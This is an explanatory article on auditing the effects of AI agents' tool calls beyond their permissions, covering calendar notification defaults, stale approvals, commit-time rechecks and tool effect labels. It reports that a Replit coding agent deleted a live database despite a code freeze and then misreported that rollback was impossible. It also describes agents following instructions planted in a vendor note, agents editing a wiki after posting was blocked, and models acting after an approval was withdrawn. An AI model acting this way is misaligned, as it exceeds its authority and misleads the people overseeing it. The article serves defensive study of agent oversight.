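# Auditing what an AI agent's actions did, not only what it was allowed to do

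## How an agent acts through tools, and what a permission decides

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Agents edit code, update customer records, book travel and send email. These actions change things outside the conversation, so the people who deploy agents need a way to control them. Most controls in use apply before an action, when a person or a program decides whether the agent may take it. An audit of effects comes afterwards and establishes what the action changed.

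An organizer has a project review in her calendar for Thursday at 10 a.m. Two colleagues are coming, along with two guests from a client company that uses a different calendar system. On Tuesday she tells her agent to move the review to Friday at 2 p.m.

### From the instruction to the lasting change

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a surrounding program, the agent harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. A tool is a function that software offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the fields it accepts. Google's *MCP Reference* describes it as a capability "to perform an action in the real world". MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside software, and it lets the model itself select and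 call tools. A tool call is a structured request from the agent that software then carries out.

To move the review, the agent searches the calendar for the event's ID and then calls a tool named update_event. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, this tool accepts more than twenty fields, but only the event ID is required. The agent needs to add only the new start time, because the service keeps the meeting's length unless the call changes it. Most fields that the agent leaves out keep their old values, but the one that controls email notifications for the update has a documented default of notifying all attendees. A call containing only the event ID and the new start time therefore sends email to the guests.

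At this point the organizer knows why she is moving the meeting and whom she would like to tell first. The agent has her one-line instruction, whatever it read in the calendar, and the tool's description. The calendar service has the guest list and the notification default, but no information about her reasons.

The permission checks come next. A permission is a standing rule or credential that allows a kind of call. When the organizer connected her calendar to the agent, perhaps months ago, she signed in to her Google account and granted the application a credential with a certain scope, which is the range of data and operations it covers. The update_event tool works with either of two scopes, and Google describes the narrower one as "View and edit events on all your calendars." The check therefore passes for Friday's review, and it would also pass if the agent moved every meeting she has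 until the end of the year. Google also has the agent's connection inherit the user's permissions, so the agent cannot edit a calendar that she could not edit herself.

An approval is a decision by a person or a program to let one particular action go ahead, so it is narrower than a permission. Google's calendar server can send the user a confirmation form before sensitive actions, such as changes to shared events, but the user's approval never overrides a block set by the organization's administrator. The agent's own application may also require approval. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the company's assistant Claude by default gets explicit approval for each action it takes on the user's behalf. In Claude's Auto mode, actions can run without a prompt unless an automated check flags them as risky or the organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that this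 check can miss risky actions.

Applications often decide whether to show a prompt by reading a tool's annotations, which are true-or-false labels for whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with an "open world" of external entities. Google labels update_event as non-destructive and closed-world, although the tool notifies external attendees by default. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the meaning of "external" depends on where the server runs. In a post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says it might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine. The project also treats every annotation as a hint that applications must not trust unless it comes from a trusted server. Still, an application that showed prompts only for destructive or open-world tools would let this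 call through without one, and the client's staff would get the email.

Suppose the organizer does see a prompt. Under the protocol's guidance, applications should show users the inputs of a call before sending it. If the prompt contains only the fields the agent filled in, she sees an event ID and "Friday, 2 p.m." and clicks to approve. She has clearly approved a new time, but it is much less clear that she has approved an email to the client.

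The service then executes the call and changes some state. State is the condition of a system at a given moment, such as the entries in a calendar, the rows in a database, or the files on a disk. An effect is any change in the world that an action causes, whether or not the call described it. The first effect here is the new time in the organizer's own calendar. The colleagues' copies of the event also move to the new time. Google explains that inviting someone to an event puts a copy of it on that person's calendar, where the guest's own sharing settings determine who else can see it.

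The client's staff may depend on the email to learn that an event has changed. Google (2018) announced that guests who do not use its calendar would always get an email when an event changed, because some other calendar systems had not updated without one, leaving people with outdated details. Programs that call the calendar service can now choose a setting that sends no notifications, according to Google's *Events* reference. The reference also warns that an older setting, now deprecated, could let some emails out even when switched off. An agent that suppressed the emails to be discreet might leave the client expecting a meeting on Thursday.

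A side effect is an effect that was not part of the task. Most people who move a meeting want the guests to hear about it, so the email to the guests is usually not a side effect. But if the organizer had planned to phone the client first, the email to the client is a side effect, while the email to her colleagues is not. The tool call is the same in both cases and only what she wanted differs, so an audit needs some statement of the expected effects, written before the action.

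The service returns the updated event to the agent, including its new start and end times and its guest list. The documented response has no field that lists the emails sent. The agent uses this response to write a message telling the organizer that the review is now on Friday at 2 p.m.

The tool trace is the record of the calls an agent made and the responses it received. (Anthropic uses "trace" and "transcript" for a fuller record, which also includes the model's reasoning and other outputs.) The trace of this task contains only a search, an update and the two responses. A reader who knows Google's notification default can infer from it that the service probably sent emails, but other readers would have no reason to suspect this.

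Meanwhile, one of the client's staff reads the notice and changes a train ticket. The agent finished its task long before, and the trace ends at the service's last response. Google's systems may have a record of the emails, but only the client and the railway know about the ticket, so nobody, including the organizer, has a full list of what changed.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this division of labor in general terms, as one between the task owner, the agent, the tool side that translates a call into a concrete request, and the backend that executes it. Even when each does its part correctly, the signals they exchange may not identify every lasting change. In the paper's running example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a database trigger (a stored rule that runs automatically when a row changes) then inserts a notification that nobody approved. The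 agent's request was well formed, and the database returned success. Reading back the invoice would confirm its new status but would not reveal the notification.

### Allowed, executed, reported successful, and only the intended effect

People tend to compress all of this into "it worked". There are four claims in that phrase, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What it means for the meeting | Where the evidence is |
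|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The credential, the rules and any approval let the update through | Permission settings and approval records |
| Executed | The service moved the event | The event as the calendar now stores it |
| Reported successful | The service returned no error and the agent told the organizer that the review had moved | The tool trace and the agent's message |
| Had only the intended effect | The review is on Friday, the right people know, and nothing else changed | The organizer's calendar, the guests' calendars and the outgoing mail, compared with what she wanted |

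A call can be allowed but not executed. For example, a colleague might delete the review just after the agent looks up its ID, or the calendar service might be down. This is usually the easiest failure to notice because the Model Context Protocol gives tools a standard way to return an error. The agent can then try again or tell the organizer.

A failure is harder to handle when the service executes the call but no report of success arrives. The service may move the review, but the connection drops before the response arrives, or the application stops waiting (the protocol advises applications to set time limits on tool calls). The agent then gets an error even though the review has moved. If it tells the organizer that the move failed, she may pick another slot by hand, and the guests will get two notices with different times. The same fault can cost money. Zhang and colleagues point out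 that retrying a payment whose response was lost can pay the bill twice.

The last claim is the most important for this subject because it can be false even when the other three are true. This happened when the email reached the client before the organizer's phone call. It can also happen with time zones. Google tells callers to omit the time zone unless the user states one, and the service then uses the user's own. If the organizer meant 2 p.m. in the client's city, the service schedules the review for the wrong hour and returns a normal response.

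Other calendar systems have similar side effects. In Outlook, according to Microsoft's *Update event*, removing one attendee who belongs to a distribution list sends a meeting update to all the attendees. In *Save event should have options avoid send out meeting emails to attendees*, an undated post on a Microsoft forum, a developer named Xu describes synchronizing events between an app and Microsoft's calendar. Saving an event automatically sent its meeting email, even for past events, so thousands of customers received old invitations again and Xu had to apologize to them. This is one developer's account and no AI agent was involved, but the mechanism is the same. As far as the post shows, the app was allowed to save those events and the saves worked.

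"Reported successful" also covers two kinds of report that differ in reliability. The calendar service's response comes from the system that made the change. The agent's closing message is text that a model generated, and it may report a failure as a success or a success as a failure. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents, states that "the agent's own report is not evidence". In its example, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database belonging to the company SaaStr. The agent then stated that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

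A later one of the four claims can be true even when an earlier one is not. A move whose response got lost may still have had the intended effect, so an error message does not prove to an auditor that nothing changed.

### What permissions do well

Permissions are still a valuable control because they apply before any harm occurs, which is decisive when an action can't be undone. The organizer can't unsend an email once it has reached the client, for example. UT Austin therefore matches the control to the consequences of the action. Reading a file or editing a local copy can run automatically, while sending email or publishing grades needs a human to approve the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or a special emergency procedure. Moving a meeting arguably needs exact approval too, because it sends email to people outside the company.

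An approval of that kind is stricter than a click on "allow". In the lecture's design, the agent first prepares a complete description of the action, including its targets, values, timing and the conditions that must still hold. The approver accepts only that description. The approval works once, expires after 15 minutes in the sample code, and becomes void if the content changes. The program checks the conditions again just before execution. For the meeting, the description would include the email's recipients, so the organizer could remove the client.

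Permissions also take little effort to check. Comparing a credential's scope with the scope a tool requires is a quick lookup, one rule can govern thousands of calls, and the check needs no access to the guests' inboxes. Approval by a person takes more effort. The Model Context Protocol project observes that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed environment. An agent that runs overnight may have no one to ask for approval. Google lets some unattended integrations run only the actions that do not require interactive approval.

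A permission that software enforces does not depend on the model's cooperation. In the SaaStr case, the user had repeatedly declared a code freeze, but only in words, and the agent's credential still gave it access to the live database. The agent deleted records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. A credential without access to that database would have prevented the loss, while an audit could only have discovered it.

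An audit of effects adds evidence about the fourth claim by comparing a record of what changed, taken from the affected systems, with the changes someone accepted beforehand. It can uncover an email sent too early or a meeting scheduled at the wrong hour in time for a person to fix what can still be fixed and tighten the permission before the next tool call.

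## What a permission check cannot see

A permission check compares a request with a rule, but whether the effect is acceptable often depends on a fact that is in neither. That fact may be in a database's configuration, an edit a colleague made a minute ago, or a file the agent read ten steps earlier.

### Six ways a permitted call goes wrong

A call can trigger changes that it does not name, like the notification that a hidden database trigger added to the invoice update. Programs that the agent starts can also cause such changes. UT Austin gives the example of a pipeline that calls Canvas, a course management system that holds students' grades. The agent's tool call only starts the pipeline, and the running program then sends the request to Canvas, so no permission rule applies to that request. Operating-system isolation limits what the program can reach, but it does not distinguish correct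 grades from incorrect ones.

The facts behind an approval can change before the action is carried out. Zhang and colleagues describe an approved payment to a vendor who is then added to a blocklist. The call is the same and the credential still works, but nobody would approve the payment now. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories (vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed) for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve a command that ran a script, and the approval still held after someone rewrote the script.

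A name, default or query can resolve to something other than what the approver intended. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) describe an approved payment to "merchant 9", which is an alias. An adapter, the software that translates the request for the payment system, looks up the account. If a faulty or compromised adapter fills in an attacker's account, the operation is still a permitted payment of the approved amount. This can happen even if nothing changes between approval and execution. In the other 12 of Santos-Grueiro's advisories, the product executed something the approval had never covered, such as a command in Cursor with arguments the user could not see.

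A credential can grant more access than its owner realizes. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that AWS's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the company's position is that the engineers had broader permissions than expected. Amazon calls the event extremely limited, says it affected a single service, and lists mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards. If Amazon's account is right, the permission check correctly applied access controls that were themselves misconfigured.

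Individually harmless steps can combine to cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved, and the file name is unremarkable. The send is forbidden only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

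Finally, a request classified as a read can still change data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that applications may automatically approve any tool whose annotation marks it as read-only. The tool's developer writes that annotation, if there is one. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. The web has a similar convention, in which a GET request fetches a page and a POST request submits something, but a website can break it by saving an edit in response to a GET request. OpenAI agents that the company had blocked from posting edited a public wiki this way, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*.

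### Approving the effect instead of the call

A person can approve a tool call and get a different effect because an alias, a query, a default or the underlying state has resolved differently. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and tests one remedy, which is to show people the effect they are approving.

Suppose an administrator approves the deletion of every account that matches a saved search for inactive users. At the time of approval, the search finds 12 accounts. Overnight, another program marks 300 more accounts as inactive. The agent then runs the exact call the administrator approved, and it deletes 312 accounts.

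*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes EffectGuard, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. EffectGuard first does a dry run, working out what a call would change without changing it, and asks the user to approve those specific effects (here, the deletion of 12 particular accounts). It works out the effects again immediately before execution and lets the call through only if they fall within what the user approved. It would allow the call if it now deleted only 11 of those 12 accounts, but would block it if it deleted 312.

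The experiment used 1,377 valid tool proposals from real language models, in four controlled environments with four API designs. When the approval covered a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of the proposals (about 107) had an unsafe effect broader than the one approved. None did with EffectGuard, and EffectGuard blocked no harmless calls.

Simpler remedies did worse. Snapshot locking, which ties an approval to the state at the moment of approval, also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless calls whose effect had not grown. Replacing names with concrete values before asking for approval worked well where it was possible, but that was only 49.0% of cases. It still let unsafe effects through when a pointer could change after the approval or when the service filled in a default.

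The 7.8% rate was measured in these test environments, not among agents at work. It also depends heavily on how developers design their tools. Interfaces that accept dynamic handles, such as a saved search or a pointer to the latest version, produced substantially more opportunities for stale consent than interfaces that require concrete values. A developer could remove part of the problem by making the agent pass the 12 account numbers.

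The main practical difficulty is the dry run. A database can often execute a change inside a transaction, report the result and then undo it, but an email provider or a bank may not offer an equivalent. A dry run also can only include consequences inside the system that performs it. It could list the guests who will receive an email about a meeting, but not that one of them will change a train ticket as a result.

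### The same action with a different history

An accurate preview can still mislead. In the invoice example, a dry run would show that the agent is about to send report.csv to the auditor, which is what the user expects. To recognize the violation, a reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file.

*Same Action, Different Justification* isolates this problem with a benchmark of matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters, but only one is properly authorized. The pairs fall into five families. In two, the user's request is enough to tell the runs apart. In others, the runs differ in whether the action stays within delegated authority, or whether a verifiable chain connects it to a user's instruction.

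Keyword filters separated none of the pairs in *Same Action, Different Justification* because their input was the same on both sides. A language model that judged the user's input and the action did well on the two families where the request is enough to judge the action, but scored 0% on the other three. In the family where the runs differed in whether the chain was verifiable, it usually erred by allowing the unauthorized action. Three stronger models also failed on this family, which suggests that the failures came from missing information rather than from weak models.

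A checker with trusted records of each action's origin and delegated scope separated all five families. However, the test environment supplied those records and they contain the answer, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. *Same Action, Different Justification* also notes that a valid chain of authority does not establish that the content passed along it is sound. For example, a manager may properly authorize a payment based on a forged invoice.

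*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) applies the matched-pair design to office work and measures how much the history helps. It contains 100 risky runs, each paired with a harmless run that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent prepares and publishes a promotional update to a product. The company requires approval before publication, and only the harmless run has it. In another pair, an agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The harmless form contains only aggregate statistics, while the risky one combines customers' identifying details with their purchase histories. The remaining cases involve messages that are fine for one recipient but not for another, and edits that drifted from the user's request.

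Two language-model evaluators judged each risky run against the company's policies. The action-only evaluator received the last action with all its arguments and visible content. The state-based auditor also received the user's request, the earlier steps, and records such as approvals and data-sensitivity labels. It was instructed to reconstruct the relevant state from this material and then decide whether the action would violate a policy in that state.

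The action-only evaluator detected 9 of the 100 violations, and the state-based auditor detected 96. On a control set of 24 cases in which the action alone revealed the violation, both detected all 24. The auditor accepted 94% of the harmless twins, so it was not just flagging every run. The gap was similar across all four kinds of case. When the violation depended on a missing approval, for example, the action-only evaluator detected 1 of 25 and the auditor detected 23.

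Cong and colleagues then tested several guardrails, which are programs that screen an agent's actions and can block them. The table shows the share of violations that remained after each guardrail acted.

| Guardrail | Remaining violations that the last action reveals | Remaining violations that depend on state |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 92% | 100% |
| Rules applied to each step | 76% | 100% |
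| Rules applied to the earlier steps together | 50% | 92% |
| Language model judging the current action | 25% | 67% |
| GuardAgent, a language model reasoning over the run | 17% | 39% |

Access to the history was not enough by itself. The rules in the third row had all the earlier steps available and still missed 92% of the state-dependent violations, because they did not work out what those steps implied. (The overall scores in the paper are hard to reconcile with this breakdown. For the step rules it reports that 59% of all violations remained, whereas the breakdown and the stated number of cases imply about 79%. The separate figures are the safer guide.)

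The gap between 0.09 and 0.96 is partly a product of the test's design, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the cases so that the last action would look harmless and moved those that didn't into other sets, which lowered the action-only evaluator's score. The gap shows how much the state matters when the action reveals nothing, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Existing benchmarks can't settle that either, because they contain few such cases. By the researchers' count, the violation depended on state in only 30 of 3,057 risky items in ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web agents.

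The auditor is also a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main results), so it can be wrong. To check it, two people independently labeled 148 items. The auditor's agreement with their labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.88 overall and 0.83 on the state-dependent cases. Four other models gave similar results as auditors, detecting 88% to 97% of the violations, but the one with the highest detection rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless twins. Models may share biases that comparing them won't reveal. A company would also need orderly records of its approvals and sensitive data to give an auditor the material this one had.

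People also have trouble working out the consequences of a request from a history of events. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make a total of 960 decisions on whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth design contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of the consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. This reduced approvals to 24.2%.

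Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence in any form. The extra benefit of the consequence statement over the log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. Compared with the conventional prompt, the consequence statement raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Real reviewers could easily do worse than these volunteers, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, while in practice it may be one in a thousand.

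### Harm that has not happened yet

The evidence so far favors checking more than permissions, but it doesn't show that checking effects is enough. Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent deployed by an unnamed e-commerce company. The agent drafts promotional copy, reads sales data and customer segments, and sends campaign drafts to an outside marketing platform.

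The agent did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks with only 8% of outcomes violating policy. The state-based audit, which cost a fraction of a cent per action, gave a residual risk of 61%, meaning that in 61% of risky workflows the agent's proposed last action would still break a policy. The false-alarm rate on harmless workflows was 2.5%.

Much of the difference between 8% and 61% comes from timing. If a campaign draft contains the company's internal cost prices but is still in a folder, an audit that compares outgoing messages with the expected ones will find nothing wrong, because no message has gone out. The violation will happen when somebody, or the agent, syncs the draft, which is a routine step. Auditing only realized effects misses such pending violations, so an auditor also has to examine what the agent has prepared.

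The 61% figure is somewhat more reliable than a model's judgment alone, because Cong and colleagues replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and counted it only if fixed rules confirmed that it would violate a policy. However, the replay started from the auditor's reconstruction of the state, so a mistake there could carry over into the confirmation. The audit also covered only one agent at one company, and it examined recorded runs without blocking any actions.

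### Checking again at the moment of execution

A defender of permissions can reply that most of these checks happen too early and with too little information, and that a better check would come at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. Santos-Grueiro proposes one such check, called commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent verifies, in the same indivisible step, that a current approval covers that exact effect and that the facts behind the approval still hold.

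The facts a permission check relies on must all belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but then withdraws the second approval. A check that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although the only live approval is for version 7.

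Having the agent notice such changes itself would be easier but is unreliable. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on tasks in which an approval or another condition changed midway, under instructions that allowed a write only while the approval and its conditions held. Without any signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks with an unauthorized effect and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. When the service sent a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. When the models could instead look up the current status, GPT usually did so and had 2 unauthorized completions, but Sonnet still had 22. The models mostly respected a withdrawal they were told about, but they couldn't be relied on to check for one. Enforcing the check in the service removes the need for the model to do so.

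Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, provides the most informative test of rechecking. When an action receives authorization, Boundary-State Control issues a single-use token:

$$\tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(\mathrm{canon}(a)\,\|\,\mathrm{canon}(\pi(z))\,\|\,n\big)$$

Here a is the exact action, z is the security-relevant state at that moment, and n is a number used only once. The function π selects the parts of the state that matter, such as who is acting, with what authority and under which version of the policy. The function canon puts everything in a standard form, and MAC is a cryptographic seal made with a secret key k. Just before the effect becomes permanent, the service recomputes the action and the selected state. If they no longer match the token, or if someone has already used the token, the service withholds the effect.

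Shu started from 10,302 tool calls that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. A separate program altered the state after authorization, which made 4,403 of the calls invalid. A check at authorization let all the invalid calls through. Rechecking only the action let through 60.5% of them, and rechecking only the state and authority let through 39.0%. The full recheck let none through and still allowed all 5,899 valid calls. The changes were synthetic, but the results are strong evidence that rechecking works for approvals that go stale.

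Boundary-State Control did worse on a test written by others, Zheng and Yang's CONTINUITY suite. The suite contains 3,460 scripted scenarios, including 2,560 attacks on systems that combine several security controls. Boundary-State Control allowed all 700 harmless tasks and stopped the kinds of invalid effect it was designed to represent, but it let invalid effects through in 640 of the 2,560 attacks (25%).

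Shu traces these failures to facts that π leaves out, including where a piece of data came from, whether an adapter translated the request correctly, and whether the effect could bypass the check. In the payment to "merchant 9", for example, if the adapter substitutes the attacker's account before the system issues the token, the recheck will confirm the attacker's account. Zheng and Yang's own system let no invalid effects through on the same suite. But they built the system and the suite together, do not claim that their 32 fault classes are exhaustive, and describe the results as conformance tests, not as an estimate of real-world attack rates.

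On the original AgentDojo tasks, without the artificial changes, attacks succeeded in 1.616% of runs with or without the recheck. This makes sense, because when an agent follows a planted instruction, the action it proposes is just as authorized at execution as it was a moment before. A more restrictive policy cut the attack success rate to 0.105%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.6% to 69.4%.

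A recheck can also catch violations that build up over several steps, if it tracks the history. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and blocks a send when its sources include forbidden data. In malicious runs with two small open models, the monitor reduced unsafe effects from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each. When some event records were missing, however, it detected only 63.8% of cumulative violations, down from 86.2%.

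The other gaps are harder to close with a recheck. An overly broad credential passes the recheck just as it passed the original check, because it does grant the access. A database trigger fires as part of the write, so a recheck that ends before the write begins cannot record what the trigger changed. A GET request that edits a wiki may never be rechecked, because the people who set up the recheck classed the request as a read.

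## Specifying which effects are expected

Whether the email to the client was a side effect depends on what the organizer wanted. If an auditor asks her only afterwards, the client's reaction may influence her answer. For example, she might call the email a mistake only because the client complained. A statement of expected effects that she accepts before the agent acts avoids this problem, and a program can compare the statement with a record of what changed.

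### Required, tolerated and unchanged

A usable statement covers the changes that must happen, the extra changes that nobody minds, and the things that must stay the same. For the review, it might look like this:

| Part | Entries |
|---|---|
| Required | The review starts on Friday at 2 p.m. in the organizer's time zone. Both colleagues' copies have the new time. The client has the new time by Wednesday evening. |
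| Tolerated | The event's "last modified" time and version number change. The two colleagues get an email. |
| Unchanged | The review keeps its length, guest list and description. All other events stay as they are. The client gets no email before the organizer has phoned. |

Each entry is specific enough to check. "Move the review" would be too vague, because it does not specify whether the agent may change the guest list or notify anyone.

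An audit needs a list of tolerated effects because software constantly updates its own records. If the audit reported every new timestamp, the email to the client would be hard to find. But the list should be short, because an auditor will overlook anything on it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, tolerates only one kind of extra write: marking a message as read when the agent has also acted on it.

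Some expectations apply to several changes together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that plans a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. It books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed and each price is under the limit, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Both bookings would match a statement that listed only "one flight and one hotel", so the statement also needs a condition on the total.

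### Listing permitted changes or forbidden ones

The writer of a statement can either list every permitted change and treat all others as side effects, or list a few forbidden changes and ignore the rest.

An auditor with a full list of permitted changes can catch effects that nobody foresaw, provided the audit records cover them. In the invoice example, the notification from the hidden database trigger would not be on the list, so the auditor would flag it without having known about the trigger. This approach also produces false alarms, especially at first, when the list's writer does not yet know what the software does routinely. It misses harmful changes that the list's wording allows, such as a new start time of 2 a.m. when the list permits any new start time.

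A short list of forbidden changes takes minutes to write and produces few false alarms. It also suits open-ended tasks such as tidying a project folder, where nobody could list the permitted changes in advance, but it misses everything its author didn't think of. An organizer who forbids deleting events and emailing the client has not forbidden making the review public. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that penalizing disruptions one by one when training an agent can be enough in a narrow setting, but takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex and diverse environments.

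A policy can combine the two kinds of list. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a coding agent. The policy denies everything by default, then allows network writes, and allows writes to files in the workspace folder if the user asked for an edit. If the session contains sensitive data, it denies network writes again.

### Where expectations come from

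The user's request specifies the required change and usually little else, but it also affects which side effects are acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette with one that breaks a vase while crossing a room. Both changes are irreversible, but only the first is necessary for the task, so a blanket rule against irreversible changes would be wrong.

Business rules fill in some of what users leave out. A company can set rules once for who must approve a publication, how much an agent may spend and which data may leave the company, and apply them to every task.

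The tool's developer can also declare what the tool does. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) presents EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool has one of four effect types, each with a rule for the agent.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its inputs alone | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
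| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Listing emails | Do not repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving an event | Read the state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Sending an email, placing an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether a call is a write or destructive depends on its consequences. EffectWorld classes sending an email as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. Moving an event is a write in EffectWorld, but by the same reasoning it is arguably destructive in Google's calendar, where it also emails the guests by default.

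EffectWorld also labels each tool with an idempotence flag and a footprint. The flag records whether calling the tool twice with the same inputs leaves the same state as calling it once. The footprint names the resources the tool reads and writes. For example, the footprint of update_event is the single event whose ID the agent supplies, so an auditor can infer that the call should leave every other event unchanged. EffectWorld's checker replays the agent's calls and fails the task if anything outside the goal changed or if the agent broke one of the safety rules. It does this without human labels or a judging model.

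Such labels seem more useful to a separate checker than to the agent itself. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned a small model on office tasks and tested it on 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools. The fine-tuned model paid, canceled or refunded without confirmation 24 times, compared with 7 times for the original model. When they added the effect labels to the tool descriptions and varied the tool names in training, the count fell only to 19, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

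Outside such environments, the most common labels are the four annotations of the Model Context Protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol project, an application should assume by default that an unlabeled tool can modify and destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and deals with external entities. These cautious defaults are a sensible basis for a prompt, but the annotations are a poor basis for an expectation because four true-or-false values cannot identify which event will change or who will get an email.

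Many developers don't supply even this much. Trofimov and Novikov collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one annotation, but 45% of the collection came from one publisher that always fills in all four fields. The destructive label has no meaning for a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of the tools had a destructive label that applied.

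### Testing a declared label

A label is only a claim by the tool's developer, so under the protocol, applications should not trust it by default. The developer may lie, mislabel a tool by accident, or change the code without updating the label.

Some destructive tools are labeled as safe. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) paired destructive tools with 41 applications and toolkits that can run them. It calculates that if every application asked for approval unless a tool's label called it read-only or non-destructive, mislabeled destructive tools would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairings. Including destructive tools that the first search missed raises this to at least 10.6%. Some of these cases may be disagreements about the word "destructive". Language models classified the tools, and two people who checked a sample disagreed with the models on 5 of the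 56 tools they were sure about, each time because they considered the action reversible or harmless.

Written descriptions have the same problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the example of a tool that offers weather queries. Its code also saves the city to a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They count a tool as having undeclared side effects if

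$$\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}},$$

where Ψ_act is the set of effects the code produces and Ψ_claim is the set its description discloses. In other words, the tool has at least one effect that the description leaves out.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. Most of the inconsistent tools did something different from what their descriptions promised, often less. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the inconsistencies, or about 470 tools. People reviewed 200 tools the model had flagged and 200 it had passed, and found 8 wrongly flagged and 5 wrongly passed. At the latter rate, the model would have missed several hundred inconsistencies among the roughly 15,000 tools it passed, so 9.93% is probably too low.

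An auditor can test a label by calling the tool on a test account and comparing the account before and after. If a "read-only" tool changes something, the label is false, but finding no change only shows that the label was accurate for the inputs tested.

### Analyzing the tool's code

Static analysis examines a program without running it and considers every path the program could take, so it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Adam and colleagues at Brown University use it to look for calls to known library functions that write files or use the network. Their analyzer then produces a synopsis, a short list of the tool's possible effects and the inputs that flow into them.

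The main example is a tool named write_file. Its description mentions only writing content to a file, but code added for the example also sends the tool's name and the content's length to a metrics service. The synopsis lists a file write that depends on the path and the content, and a network write that depends on the content. A user who edits proprietary code could therefore reject the tool before its first call.

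Static analysis has trouble with values that are known only when the program runs. The agent supplies the path for write_file, so the analyzer has to assume that the tool could overwrite any file on the machine. Adam and colleagues solve this with small sandboxes inside the tool's code. A sandbox checks the actual path just before each write, and the analyzer verifies that the developer has put sandboxes everywhere they are needed.

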